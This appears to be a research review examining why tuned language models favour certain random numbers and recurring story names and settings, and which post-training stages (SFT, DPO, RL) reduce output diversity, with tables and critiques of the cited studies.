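Ansari concludes that the base model doesn't predict which number the tuned model will favour. That may be too strong, because some base distributions were so flat that their top number meant little. OLMo-2-7B's top number, for example, was 19, with a probability of 4.5 percent, compared with 3.3 percent if all numbers were equally likely. A better test would check whether the tuned model's favourite tends to rank high in the base distribution, and Ansari has released the distributions needed to run it.

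A tuned model's top number can also depend on how its reply begins. Qwen3-1.7B's top number was 15 with the "Answer: " opening, but 12, at 80.7 percent, without it.

### Endpoints, round numbers and odd numbers

Tuned models almost never return the lowest or highest number in the range. Base models already gave each endpoint only 30 to 60 percent as much probability as the numbers in between got on average, depending on the range. In tuned models, the median ratio was below 0.1 percent at every range.

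The contrast between base and tuned models is sharper for round numbers, because base models don't avoid them. When choosing from 1 to 100, base models picked multiples of 10 below 100 at 92 percent of the rate expected if all numbers were equally likely, while tuned models almost never picked them. For the other multiples of 5, the figure fell from 110 percent in base models to 16 percent in tuned models. Multiples of 10 also lost most of their share in the 1 to 30 range, but that result is based on only two numbers, 10 and 20.

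Concentration explains some of this. A model that puts nearly all its probability on 42 has almost none left for any other number, so a near-zero figure for multiples of 10 doesn't by itself show that being round makes them less likely. Two details suggest that it does. First, concentration should affect the nine multiples of 10 and the ten other multiples of 5 about equally, yet the multiples of 10 lost more. Second, in the 1 to 100 range, the top number was 50 in four of the 16 base cases and 10 in another two, whereas the most common favourites of tuned models were 42, 73, 47 and 53. The best evidence on endpoints comes from the 1 to 5 range, where two of the five numbers are endpoints but 3 or 4 was the favourite in 32 of 33 tuned cases.

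Tuned models also favour odd numbers, though an uncontrolled comparison of odd and even numbers exaggerates how much. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.98, so it favoured odd numbers by at least 49 to 1, but this could be due entirely to a preference for 17. Avoiding multiples of 10 also shifts a model toward odd numbers, because those multiples are all even. In the 1 to 5 range, the uncontrolled comparison showed odd numbers favoured by a factor of 7.32, but only because 3 was popular.

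To correct for this, Ansari removed the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and each model's favourite, and then compared how often models picked the average odd number and the average even one. The median odd-to-even ratio in tuned models was 1.64 for numbers up to 20, 1.24 up to 30 and 2.09 up to 100. In the first two ranges, 12 of the 33 tuned cases leaned toward even numbers, a split that chance could easily produce. A large majority, 27 of 33, leaned toward odd only in the 1 to 100 range. All 16 base cases also leaned toward odd in that range, but with a much smaller median ratio of 1.16. The tuned models' median of 2.09 depends on a few popular numbers, since it fell to 1.20 when Ansari removed each model's top three.

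Ansari's data can't show whether tuned models also favour primes. Once the even numbers and multiples of 5 are excluded, the only non-primes left between 1 and 30 are 9, 21 and 27, so a model that avoided multiples of 3 would look just like one that favoured primes.

Evidence from some larger models is mixed. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measured which numbers models prefer, which is a different task from picking one at random. Primes won 64 to 73 percent of the time, and larger numbers won 70 to 79 percent. Multiples of 10 won only 37 percent of the time with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, but most of the models showed no preference based on divisibility.

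### Favourites by range

Ansari's 33 tuned cases come from 17 models, nearly all measured both with and without the "Answer: " opening. The next table shows the most common favourite number for each range.

| Range | Tuned favourite | Tuned cases | Base favourite | Base cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 3 | 13 of 16 |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 7 | 11 of 16 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 15 | 5 of 16 |
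| 1–30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 17 | 6 of 16 |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 50 | 4 of 16 |

On the two shortest ranges, base and tuned models share a favourite, and tuning mostly makes them choose it more often. On ranges that go beyond 10, no number leads in even half the tuned cases. From 1 to 100, 42 led most often, followed by 73 with six cases and 47 and 53 with two each. The most common favourite falls anywhere from 42 to 70 percent of the way up the range, so the models don't seem to favour a fixed position either.

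### Sampling larger models and other languages

Counting answers is less precise, but it extends the comparison to models that Ansari couldn't measure. For *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Javier Coronado-Blázquez asked six tuned models for numbers in seven languages, with three ranges and six temperatures. He made 100 calls for each combination, or 75,600 in total. The most common answers were 3 and 4 for the range 1 to 5, 5 and 7 for 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100. Ansari's small models have the same favourites on the two short ranges, but one of 37, 47 and 73 ranked first in only nine of the 33 tuned cases for 1 to 100.

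The answers varied considerably with the language of the request. At a temperature of 2, Google's Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time in English, 57 percent of the time in French and 34 percent in Japanese. Asked in Japanese for a number from 1 to 5, it most often chose 1, an endpoint. Llama 3.1 favoured 8 over 7 in Chinese and Russian. Coronado-Blázquez attributes the favourites to the training text, which differs between languages, but tested no base models and so couldn't separate the effects of pretraining and tuning.

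The favourites are more likely to come from passages in which somebody picks a number than from the overall frequency of numbers in text. Numbers beginning with 1 are the most common in many kinds of data, yet the models hardly ever answered 1, so they aren't simply repeating the most common numbers.

Reasoning before answering did little to reduce the skew. The reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 included imaginary dice, the digits of π and the time of day, and sometimes went through about 40 candidates. The model's answers were a little more varied than those of most other models but still heavily skewed, and they often differed from the number its reasoning had arrived at.

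In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls at temperature 1. It answered 42 in 78 percent of them and used only 15 of the 100 numbers. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model always complied, but 37 then made up 52 percent of the answers. Ruling out 7 in the 1 to 10 range moved 71 percent of the answers to 3.

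Banning 42 may not have changed the model's other preferences. If 37 had already accounted for about 12 percent of the answers, removing 42 and rescaling the rest would give the same 52 percent. Either way, 42's fame as the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* can't explain the whole skew.

The researchers repeated the 1 to 100 test on five other tuned models:

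| Model | Favourite | Share of answers | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

A fair generator would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 draws, and its most common number would make up about 3 percent of them. GPT-5.4 comes much closer to this than the other models, so a recent tuned model doesn't have to collapse onto one answer. DeepSeek-V3.2's favourite is an endpoint, so the near-total avoidance of endpoints that Ansari found in small models doesn't hold for every large one. Llama's preference for 53 also appears with a different prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) prints four of Llama's replies to another request for a number from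 1 to 100, and all four are 53.

A favourite number can also distort choices that don't involve numbers. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, and it answered A in all 200 calls. They then told it to first draw a number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. The procedure is sound, but every number it drew was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it still always answered A. But when they asked for 20 outcomes in one reply, the proportions were within 5 percentage points of the target.

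### Do models choose numbers as people do?

In *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*, Kubovy and Psotka (1976) give the standard psychological account. They asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Pooled with earlier surveys, their results gave the 28.4 percent figure for 7. They argued that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous. The endpoints seem too obvious, 5 is the traditional midpoint, and the even numbers and multiples of 3 belong to familiar groups, which leaves 7.

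Further experiments suggested that people don't favour 7 for its own sake. According to Ian Leslie's newsletter The Ruffian, only about 17 percent of people chose 7 when the range was 6 to 15, or when the experimenter gave 7 as an example. People asked for a number in the twenties chose 27 about 28 percent of the time, but in the seventies only 15.5 percent chose 77, which the researchers thought looked trite. A rival explanation is that people choose 7 because of its cultural importance, and *A short note on number preference* argues for reconciling the two explanations.

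Tuned models resemble people in some of these respects. They favour 7 when choosing from 1 to 10, mostly avoid endpoints, and lean toward odd numbers on the longest range. As with people, the preference for 7 depends on the range, since 7 was the favourite in only two of the 33 tuned cases from 1 to 20. But the models don't avoid midpoints. Their favourite from 1 to 5 is 3, the midpoint, and Ansari found only a slight dip near the middle of 1 to 100.

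There is some evidence that people also avoid round numbers, although Ansari treats this as a difference between models and people because it isn't part of Kubovy and Psotka's account. Multiples of 10 were the least popular choices in the informal YouTube survey of 200,000 people. Upworthy reports that the most popular were 7, 73, 77 and 37. Two of those are common favourites among models, but 42 isn't on the list. It fits better with people's favourite numbers than with their random ones. In *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, Nelson (2013) asked one group for a random number from 1 to 100 and another for their favourite. He singled out 42 among the favourites, while 5, 67 and 69 tied for first among the random numbers.

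Models may also favour large numbers more than people do. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* found that most of the models it tested favoured the upper half of the 1 to 100 range, and it claims that people do the same. However, the random numbers in Nelson's survey averaged 46.9, a little below the middle. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014), in *Not all numbers are equal*, found that adults producing random sequences from 1 to 10 favoured small numbers, though producing a sequence is a different task from choosing a single number.

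Tuned models differ from people most in how often their favourite number comes up. The excess of 7s alone puts people's choices at least 0.184 from uniform. That is close to the median for Ansari's base models when choosing from 1 to 10, while the median for tuned models is about four times as high. The ranges and questions weren't identical, but base models seem roughly as uneven as people, and tuned models far more uneven. Learning from human choices could explain why 7 is the most common answer, but copying those choices faithfully wouldn't make it come up 97 percent of the time, as it did when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o.

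### Prompts, model size and training data

None of Ansari's models has more than 8 billion parameters, and the main results come from one English prompt. The larger models that Jang and colleagues sampled also strongly favour certain numbers, but without matching base versions for comparison, those results don't show what tuning changed.

A more serious problem is that only the base models saw two worked examples, with answers of 4 for a range of 1 to 7 and 9 for a range of 1 to 12. Neither answer is an endpoint or a multiple of 5, so the examples could have made the base models less likely to choose endpoints. Because the two answers differ, they might also have led to a more even spread.

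An experiment by Jang and colleagues suggests that the prompts explain only part of the gap. They gave the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same prompt, with three worked examples, and asked for random choices with stated probabilities. The average TV from the requested distributions was 0.198 for the base model and 0.459 for the tuned one. The tuned model scored 0.540 in its normal chat format, so about three-quarters of the difference remained when the prompt was the same. They also made models by adding different proportions of the weight changes from tuning to the base model. TV rose steadily with the proportion added, reaching 0.519 at 125 percent of the full change. These tasks had at most five options, so they don't directly test the avoidance of round numbers.

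Ansari suggests that tuned models might pick up human number habits from their post-training data. This appears to be testable for OLMo-2-7B, whose favourite number from 1 to 30 changed from 19 to 17 after tuning. Researchers could search its training examples for requests to pick a number and count how often the answer was 17. Ansari says the idea can't be tested because no post-training data is public for any model in the study, but Jang and colleagues describe the full OLMo-2 pipeline as released.

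## Why do the same names and settings recur in generated stories?

When someone asks for a story with no other instructions, many tuned models write about a lighthouse keeper, sometimes named Elias. Such stories are rare in human writing and in the web text that models learn from, so models can't simply be repeating what is common. The stories do appear in post-training data, and they make up a larger share of the stories in the preference stages, but no one has tested whether those examples cause the pattern.

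### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected stories from four tuned models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and the Allen Institute for AI's 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of OLMo 3. They ran five bare prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each on every model, which produced 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words.

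A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, then picked out the characters' first names, the settings and the professions. Dropping words that fewer than half the models used left 663 candidates. A statistical test for abrupt changes in a curve narrowed these to 11 "core" words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting lighthouse, and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor.

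At least one core word appears in 88.3 percent of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2 percent, "keeper" in 48.1 percent, "Elias" in 26.5 percent, "Mara" in 16.7 percent and "Elara" in 13.1 percent. Fifty-six percent of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Other models seem to produce similar stories. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, the software engineer Daniel May tried "tell me a story" on chatbots including Grok and DeepSeek and often got stories about lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers.

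The 88.3 percent figure is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the 11 words for being common in these same stories. Every collection of stories has its most common words, and we don't know how many human stories the best 11 would cover. The figure for "lighthouse" is easier to judge, since a single setting in half of all stories is plainly unusual. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?* overstates the finding by reporting that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in two-thirds of the stories. That figure, 66.6 percent, covers "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse" in any combination, and Elias appears in only about a quarter of the stories.

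### Searching for a source

To test whether models learned these words from human fiction, Hamilton and Mimno first checked how common the words are in about 2,700 contemporary English novels (287 million words). "Elias" appears about 900 times as often in the generated stories (2,428 times per million words) as in the novels (2.7 times per million).

"Elias" and "lighthouse" are also rare in amateur fiction. Among 272,600 stories written for a Reddit forum, "Elias" appears in 50 and "lighthouse" in 235, each less than 0.1 percent. The Reddit writers were responding to specific prompts, which leave less room for a default setting than "write a story" does, but that could hardly explain a difference of several hundredfold.

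The researchers next looked at pretraining text. OLMo 3 is useful for this because its training data is public, including about 3.9 billion pretraining documents. Most web text isn't fiction, so they trained a classifier to find the passages that are. Some core words were about twice as common in those passages, but still very rare.

That left the post-training data, where the classifier identified 78,958 stories. The three names are more common in these stories than in the novels or the web fiction, though still much rarer than in the generated stories. The table gives rates per million words for some of the core words. The last column covers only the stories OLMo wrote, since the other models may have had different training data.

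| Word | Novels | Web fiction | OLMo 3's post-training stories | Stories OLMo wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 84.8 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| Keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| Mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |
| Conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

For the three names, OLMo's output looks like an exaggerated version of its post-training data. Elara is the most common in both, followed by Elias and then Mara, but the gaps are much wider in the output. Elara is twice as common as Elias in the training stories and seven times as common in the stories OLMo wrote.

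The other words don't follow this pattern. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "lighthouse" in the training stories, yet OLMo writes "lighthouse" seven times as often as "mayor". "Conductor" appears less often in OLMo's stories than in the training stories. Some process other than copying or exaggerating overall frequencies must have made "lighthouse" so common.

The overall frequency may be the wrong thing to measure, because a bare "write a story" should draw mainly on training examples that answer similarly open requests. Much of the post-training fiction is instead fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, where the characters already have names. If lighthouses are common in the responses to open requests, ordinary imitation could explain much of the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno sorted the stories into ten topics and found that the core stories clustered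 in generic fiction without dominating any topic. But they didn't separate open requests from detailed ones, so this explanation remains possible.

The classifier is also imprecise. In a test on 400 passages, half of them fiction, it had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.98, so it labeled about a third of the nonfiction as fiction. Some of the 78,958 "stories" are therefore probably not fiction, and core words may be more common in the real stories than in the full set.

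### Is the pattern stronger in preference data?

Only 3,053 of the post-training stories, or 3.9 percent, contain a core word. The share rises from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Stories | Stories with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

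(The stage counts add up to 3,010, slightly short of the paper's total.)

These figures fit the idea that preference training promotes lighthouse stories, but the mix of requests could also explain the rise. At least 70 percent of the SFT stories derive from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. Only 2.6 percent of WildChat-derived stories contain a core word, compared with 20.4 percent of stories from one collection of instructions with multiple constraints. The later stages may have a higher share because they use less of WildChat, regardless of what the raters preferred. SFT still supplies more than two-thirds of all stories with a core word.

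DPO learns from pairs of answers, so comparing the chosen answers with the rejected ones would be more informative. Hamilton and Mimno counted core words only in the chosen answers. If 8 percent of the rejected answers also contain a core word, the pairs provide little direct training signal to use these words more. If only 4 percent do, the pairs favor them. Since the data is public, anyone could make this comparison without training a model.

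The RL figure is harder still to interpret, because a stored dataset doesn't fully record which of the model's own answers the training rewarded.

Hamilton and Mimno found training documents that contain the pattern, but they didn't show that those documents produced it. The direct test would be to retrain OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories and see whether the lighthouses disappear, but they didn't do this. They also didn't collect stories from the base model, so we can't tell from their results how much of the pattern was there before any tuning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they describe the study as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.

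Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and so to favor the "safest" examples. They leave testing this to future work, though Gizmodo reports it as their explanation. It could explain why OLMo seldom writes the adult stories it was trained on, but not why it would write about a lighthouse rather than a school or a farm, which are just as safe. Typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text, is another possible explanation, but it doesn't easily explain Elara, a name that hardly appears in human fiction.

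### Different models have different favorites

The abstract of the lighthouse paper says there is little difference between models. That is roughly true of the lighthouse, but the names vary enormously, as the rates per million words show:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9.3 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 47.5 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 84.8 |
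| Elara | 2.6 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

GPT-5.4 Mini uses "Mara" about 20,000 times as often as Gemini does. The abstract suggests that all current models have probably used the preference data containing these words. Shared data might explain a shared setting, but it would not be enough to explain why each model favors a different name for its hero. Shared data also would not fully explain why models differ in the numbers they pick most often when asked for a random one.

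The name a model uses most often also depends on the kind of character the user requests. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave each model version 30 prompts asking for biographies of invented experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93 percent of its responses. Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 66 percent, but the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 used that name in only 6 percent. The researchers interpret the decline as deliberate suppression by the developer, though a change in training data could have had the same effect.

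The paper also reports that Claude models, when asked for two characters, often paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen. The link between the names seems real but modest, although the paper says such pairings far exceed chance. Across all nine Claude versions, the pair appeared in about 26 of 270 responses, roughly twice as many as chance would predict. For Claude Sonnet 4 alone, the evidence is weak. Elena appeared in 60 percent of its responses and Marcus in 30 percent, so they would appear together in 18 percent by chance, and they did so in 23 percent.

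Explanations of where the names came from are mostly guesswork. The newsletter Read Max found no trace before 2023 of anyone called Elara Voss, a name several chatbots use often. It suggests two video game characters as possible sources, Lilian Voss in *World of Warcraft* and Elara Dorne in *Star Wars: The Old Republic*, because both games have produced a lot of online text. It also suggests that models may be learning from one another's answers. That would help explain how a name so rare in novels became fairly common in OLMo's post-training stories, but not how the first model came to use it so often.

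### Lists of overused words

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built a more general profile of each model's habits, which they call a slop fingerprint. They generate stories from a set of writing prompts, count words and short phrases, and divide each frequency by its frequency in human text:

ρ = frequency in the model's stories / frequency in human text

A model's fingerprint contains the 120 words with the highest ratios, along with the top 40 two-word and top 40 three-word phrases. Each word or phrase must appear in responses to at least three prompts, which excludes a hero's name that is repeated often but only in one story.

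"Flickered" is on the lists of 98.5 percent of the 67 models, and a phrase about a voice that is barely a whisper is on the lists of 68.7 percent. The fingerprints are still more alike within a developer's family of models than between families. The blog post *using slop forensics to determine model ancestry* (2025) treats this resemblance as evidence of how models were trained. A new version of DeepSeek's R1 resembled Google's models more than OpenAI's, so the post concluded that DeepSeek had probably switched to Gemini for its synthetic training text. Training on another model's text would be one way for favorites to spread, but similar fingerprints could have other causes.

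The most common names also vary by language. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that Elara was the most common name in English stories, given to 18.0 percent of named characters. Leo was the most common in French and Spanish, and Elias in German. Google's Gemma 3 27B named 67 characters Tiber in about 80 English stories but showed no such preference in Spanish or French. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was more consistent, with Elias ranking first or second in all four languages.

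### There is no correct distribution of stories

We can say that models repeat themselves, but the size of the skew depends on the human text we choose for comparison. Stories have no reference like the uniform distribution for random numbers, so nobody knows how often a lighthouse, for example, should appear.

Paech and colleagues report a ratio of 85,513 for Elara in Gemma 3 12B. The ratio is this high partly because the name is rare in human text. If people used a name once in a billion words, a model that used it once in a million would have a ratio of 1,000. The comparison for single words also uses general English rather than fiction, so words such as "muttered" and "grinned", which are on most of the models' lists, would probably have high ratios in human novels too.

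Name frequencies in stories can also be compared with birth registries. Elias accounts for 10.0 percent of the characters in the German stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected, but only 0.7 percent of the newborns in Berlin's 2023 register, so the name's popularity among parents can't explain its frequency in the stories. However, a novelist has no reason to name characters in proportion to births.

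The amount of detail in the prompt also affects how often stories repeat. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models build each story around five pictograms, and they cite a companion study in which removing the pictograms raised the share of near-duplicate stories from 38 to 71 percent. Results from bare prompts like those in the lighthouse study therefore show what a model does when the user leaves everything open, and they probably overstate how alike its stories are when the user supplies some details.

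## Which stage of training introduces the skew?

Any stage of post-training could narrow a model's answers. Researchers who test a model after each stage usually find that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduces variety before preference training and that direct preference optimization (DPO) reduces it further. They disagree about which stage has the largest effect, and none of them has separated the effect of the ratings from the other effects of preference training.

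### A mistaken diagnosis in 2022

An early attempt to identify the stage got it wrong. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the tuned model text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. When the request was worded differently, the tuned model's top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10 and 70 percent.

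OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, although the post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". Several people told janus about the mistake, and OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned the model on human-written examples and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. RLHF had seemed a natural explanation because a model that learns to predict text does best by staying uncertain when several continuations are plausible, whereas reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well. janus had talked to dozens of people over several months about behaviour "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting, and corrected the post and apologized.

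The correction doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause. Ratings determined which outputs the model imitated, so the labellers' tastes could still have influenced what it learned. If some of the earlier models that produced those outputs had gone through RLHF, as janus suspected, text-davinci-002 could have copied a bias that RLHF had created.

Researchers at Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work, then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, they reported that this model didn't concentrate its probability on 97. They also found that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four prompts. They argued that RLHF should be less prone to collapse than ordinary fine-tuning because its KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, which limits how far entropy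 can fall.

They conceded that this limit might be too loose to matter. If the reference model chose each of the 101 integers with equal probability, a model that always answered 97 would have a KL divergence from it of ln 101, or about 4.6 nats. The penalty discourages a divergence of that size but doesn't prevent it.

Readers objected that davinci was the wrong base model for the comparison, since OpenAI had built both tuned models on code-davinci-002. When the researchers added that model, the results no longer suggested that a base model could have by far the lowest entropy, but the other findings held up. Another reader pointed out that next-token entropy can miss sameness across a whole text. A model might vary the wording of each sentence and still end every story at a wedding party. This is a serious problem for measuring stories, but less so for numbers, where the next token is usually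 the whole answer. The same reader found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than those of text-davinci-002.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published soon afterwards, showed that the model's probabilities were less well calibrated after RLHF. The Conjecture researchers added this to their post, but still said they knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more collapse than fine-tuning does.

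OpenAI never released the training data for these models, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the method or the data caused the difference. Later studies have used models whose developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each training stage.

### One base model, four recipes

Of these studies, only West and Potts's tested random numbers. They compared four tuned versions of the same base model, Llama 3.1, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three were taken after successive stages of Tulu 3, a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI: SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct, trained with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, a method that generates several answers and keeps the best for training.

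Each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid replies. Of the tuned models, the SFT model was the least skewed and Llama-Instruct, which answered 7 most of the time, was the most skewed. The tuned models' chi-squared values were at least roughly ten times those of the base models. Because chi-squared squares each deviation, a tenfold increase means that the frequencies were about three times as far from uniform. SFT alone was therefore enough to produce a substantial skew, and the later stages added to it. Every 70-billion-parameter model was more skewed than its smaller counterpart.

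West and Potts also asked for ten random integers in a single reply. Here the table shows the chi-squared values for the overall frequencies, where lower means more even:

| Size | Base | Tulu SFT | Tulu DPO | Tulu, all stages | Llama-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.9 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 | 115.1 |
| 70 billion | 29.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 43.6 |

At the smaller size, the Tulu models' numbers became less evenly distributed with each training stage. At the larger size, all three tuned models were more even than the base model, but largely because they avoided repeats. Ten fair draws from 11 numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, and most often contain three. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every tuned model most often produced none. Of the tuned models, the SFT models came closest to the pattern of a fair generator, and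 they were also usually the closest to the base models in the paper's games.

The comparison between Tulu's SFT and DPO models is the best available evidence that a preference stage makes an arbitrary choice more skewed. It doesn't show that the ratings caused the increase, because DPO also introduces new training text and a new objective.

### Following Olmo 3 through its stages

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested whether the same stages have the same effect when the data changes. They used 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They drew 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, maths problems and stories. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each output as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured the average distance between pairs of embeddings.

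Olmo 3 has three lines of tuned models. The Think line learns to reason before answering, and its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct line answers directly and learned from a wider range of sources. Both then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

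In the Think line, SFT removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity and DPO removed another 4 percent. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38 percent and DPO removed 23 percent. The final stage restored 4 percent in Think and removed 5 percent in Instruct, so the two lines ended up with similar shares of the base model's diversity, 38 and 34 percent.

Instruct's SFT stage increased diversity, even though the model was still 38 percent below the base afterward. The stage started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62 percent, and its broader examples restored some of the lost diversity. So SFT can increase diversity as well as reduce it, depending on the examples and the starting model.

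RL-Zero kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity. Its training mainly rewarded the model for passing checks, such as getting a maths problem right, so this is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning from people's preferences reduces diversity. The result also varied with the kind of check. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent, and those rewarded for working code kept 88 percent. None of this training used a KL penalty, so a penalty isn't always necessary to preserve diversity. The RL-Zero models were much less accurate than Think, solving 50 to 61 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, compared with Think's 93 percent.

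### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

Some of the lost variety may have been mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all outputs and across only the correct ones. Any drop in diversity among the correct outputs is a real narrowing.

The share of the drop in variety that remained among correct outputs differed widely between tasks. It was 83 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and 57 to 64 percent on the maths tasks. For programming problems, it was 38 percent on MBPP and less than 10 percent on HumanEval, where nearly all the lost variety had been mistakes.

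For stories, there is no such check. The stories became more alike after tuning, as the average distance between them fell from 0.54 in the base model to about 0.20 in both tuned lines. Yet a judge model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

A random-number task has no wrong answers for training to remove, so any concentration among valid answers is real narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues didn't include such a task, and they sampled at a temperature of 0.6 rather than 1.

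### Two more attempts to find the stage

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the loss to DPO. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and measured the share of questions for which all ten fell into a single group of similarly worded answers. In a series of models built on Mistral-7B, this share was zero for the base model, 1.5 percent after SFT and 4.0 percent after DPO.

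Those percentages represent zero, three and eight questions. Even if the eight included the original three, a paired test on the five that changed would give a p-value of about 0.06. Liu reports p-values below 0.003 for every step, which probably come from comparing the number of groups per question. If so, SFT also had a significant effect. In a second series, Tulu 3 on Llama 3.1, only one question in 200 had a single group at the end of training.

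Liu's measurements of token entropy are better evidence that DPO introduces the skew. Average entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so the drop at DPO was more than twice the drop at SFT. However, token entropy reflects choices of wording as well as choices between answers.

The largest effect in the paper was in Qwen3-14B, where the share of questions with a single group rose from 1.0 percent in the base model to 28.5 percent in the tuned one. Liu didn't test the stages between them, so this result can't support the claim about DPO.

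*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) compares the four stages of OLMo-2-7B and finds the biggest drop in diversity at supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The paper tests diversity by showing a separate base model ten replies and measuring how surprising the last one is after the other nine. When replies are repetitive, the last is easy to predict. The paper multiplies this surprise by a measure of how plausible the replies are, so that gibberish doesn't count as diversity.

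On 150 general instructions, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounted for about three-quarters of the total drop. On 39 prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are, SFT accounted for 63 percent of the drop and DPO for 32 percent. The p-value of 1.0 in the paper's table for the DPO step on the general instructions is almost certainly a misprint, since the effect is large and, according to the text, significant.

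### Why the answers differ

The next table shows the percentage of the base model's diversity that remains after each stage. The measures differ, so comparing stages within a row makes more sense than comparing rows.

| Study | Models and measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think, distance in meaning | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct, distance in meaning | 62% | 39% | 34% |
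| Khoriaty and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B, surprise on general instructions | 68% | 59% | 58% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B, surprise on NoveltyBench | 77% | 65% | 63% |
| Liu | Mistral-7B series, entropy per token | 90% | 66% | not tested |

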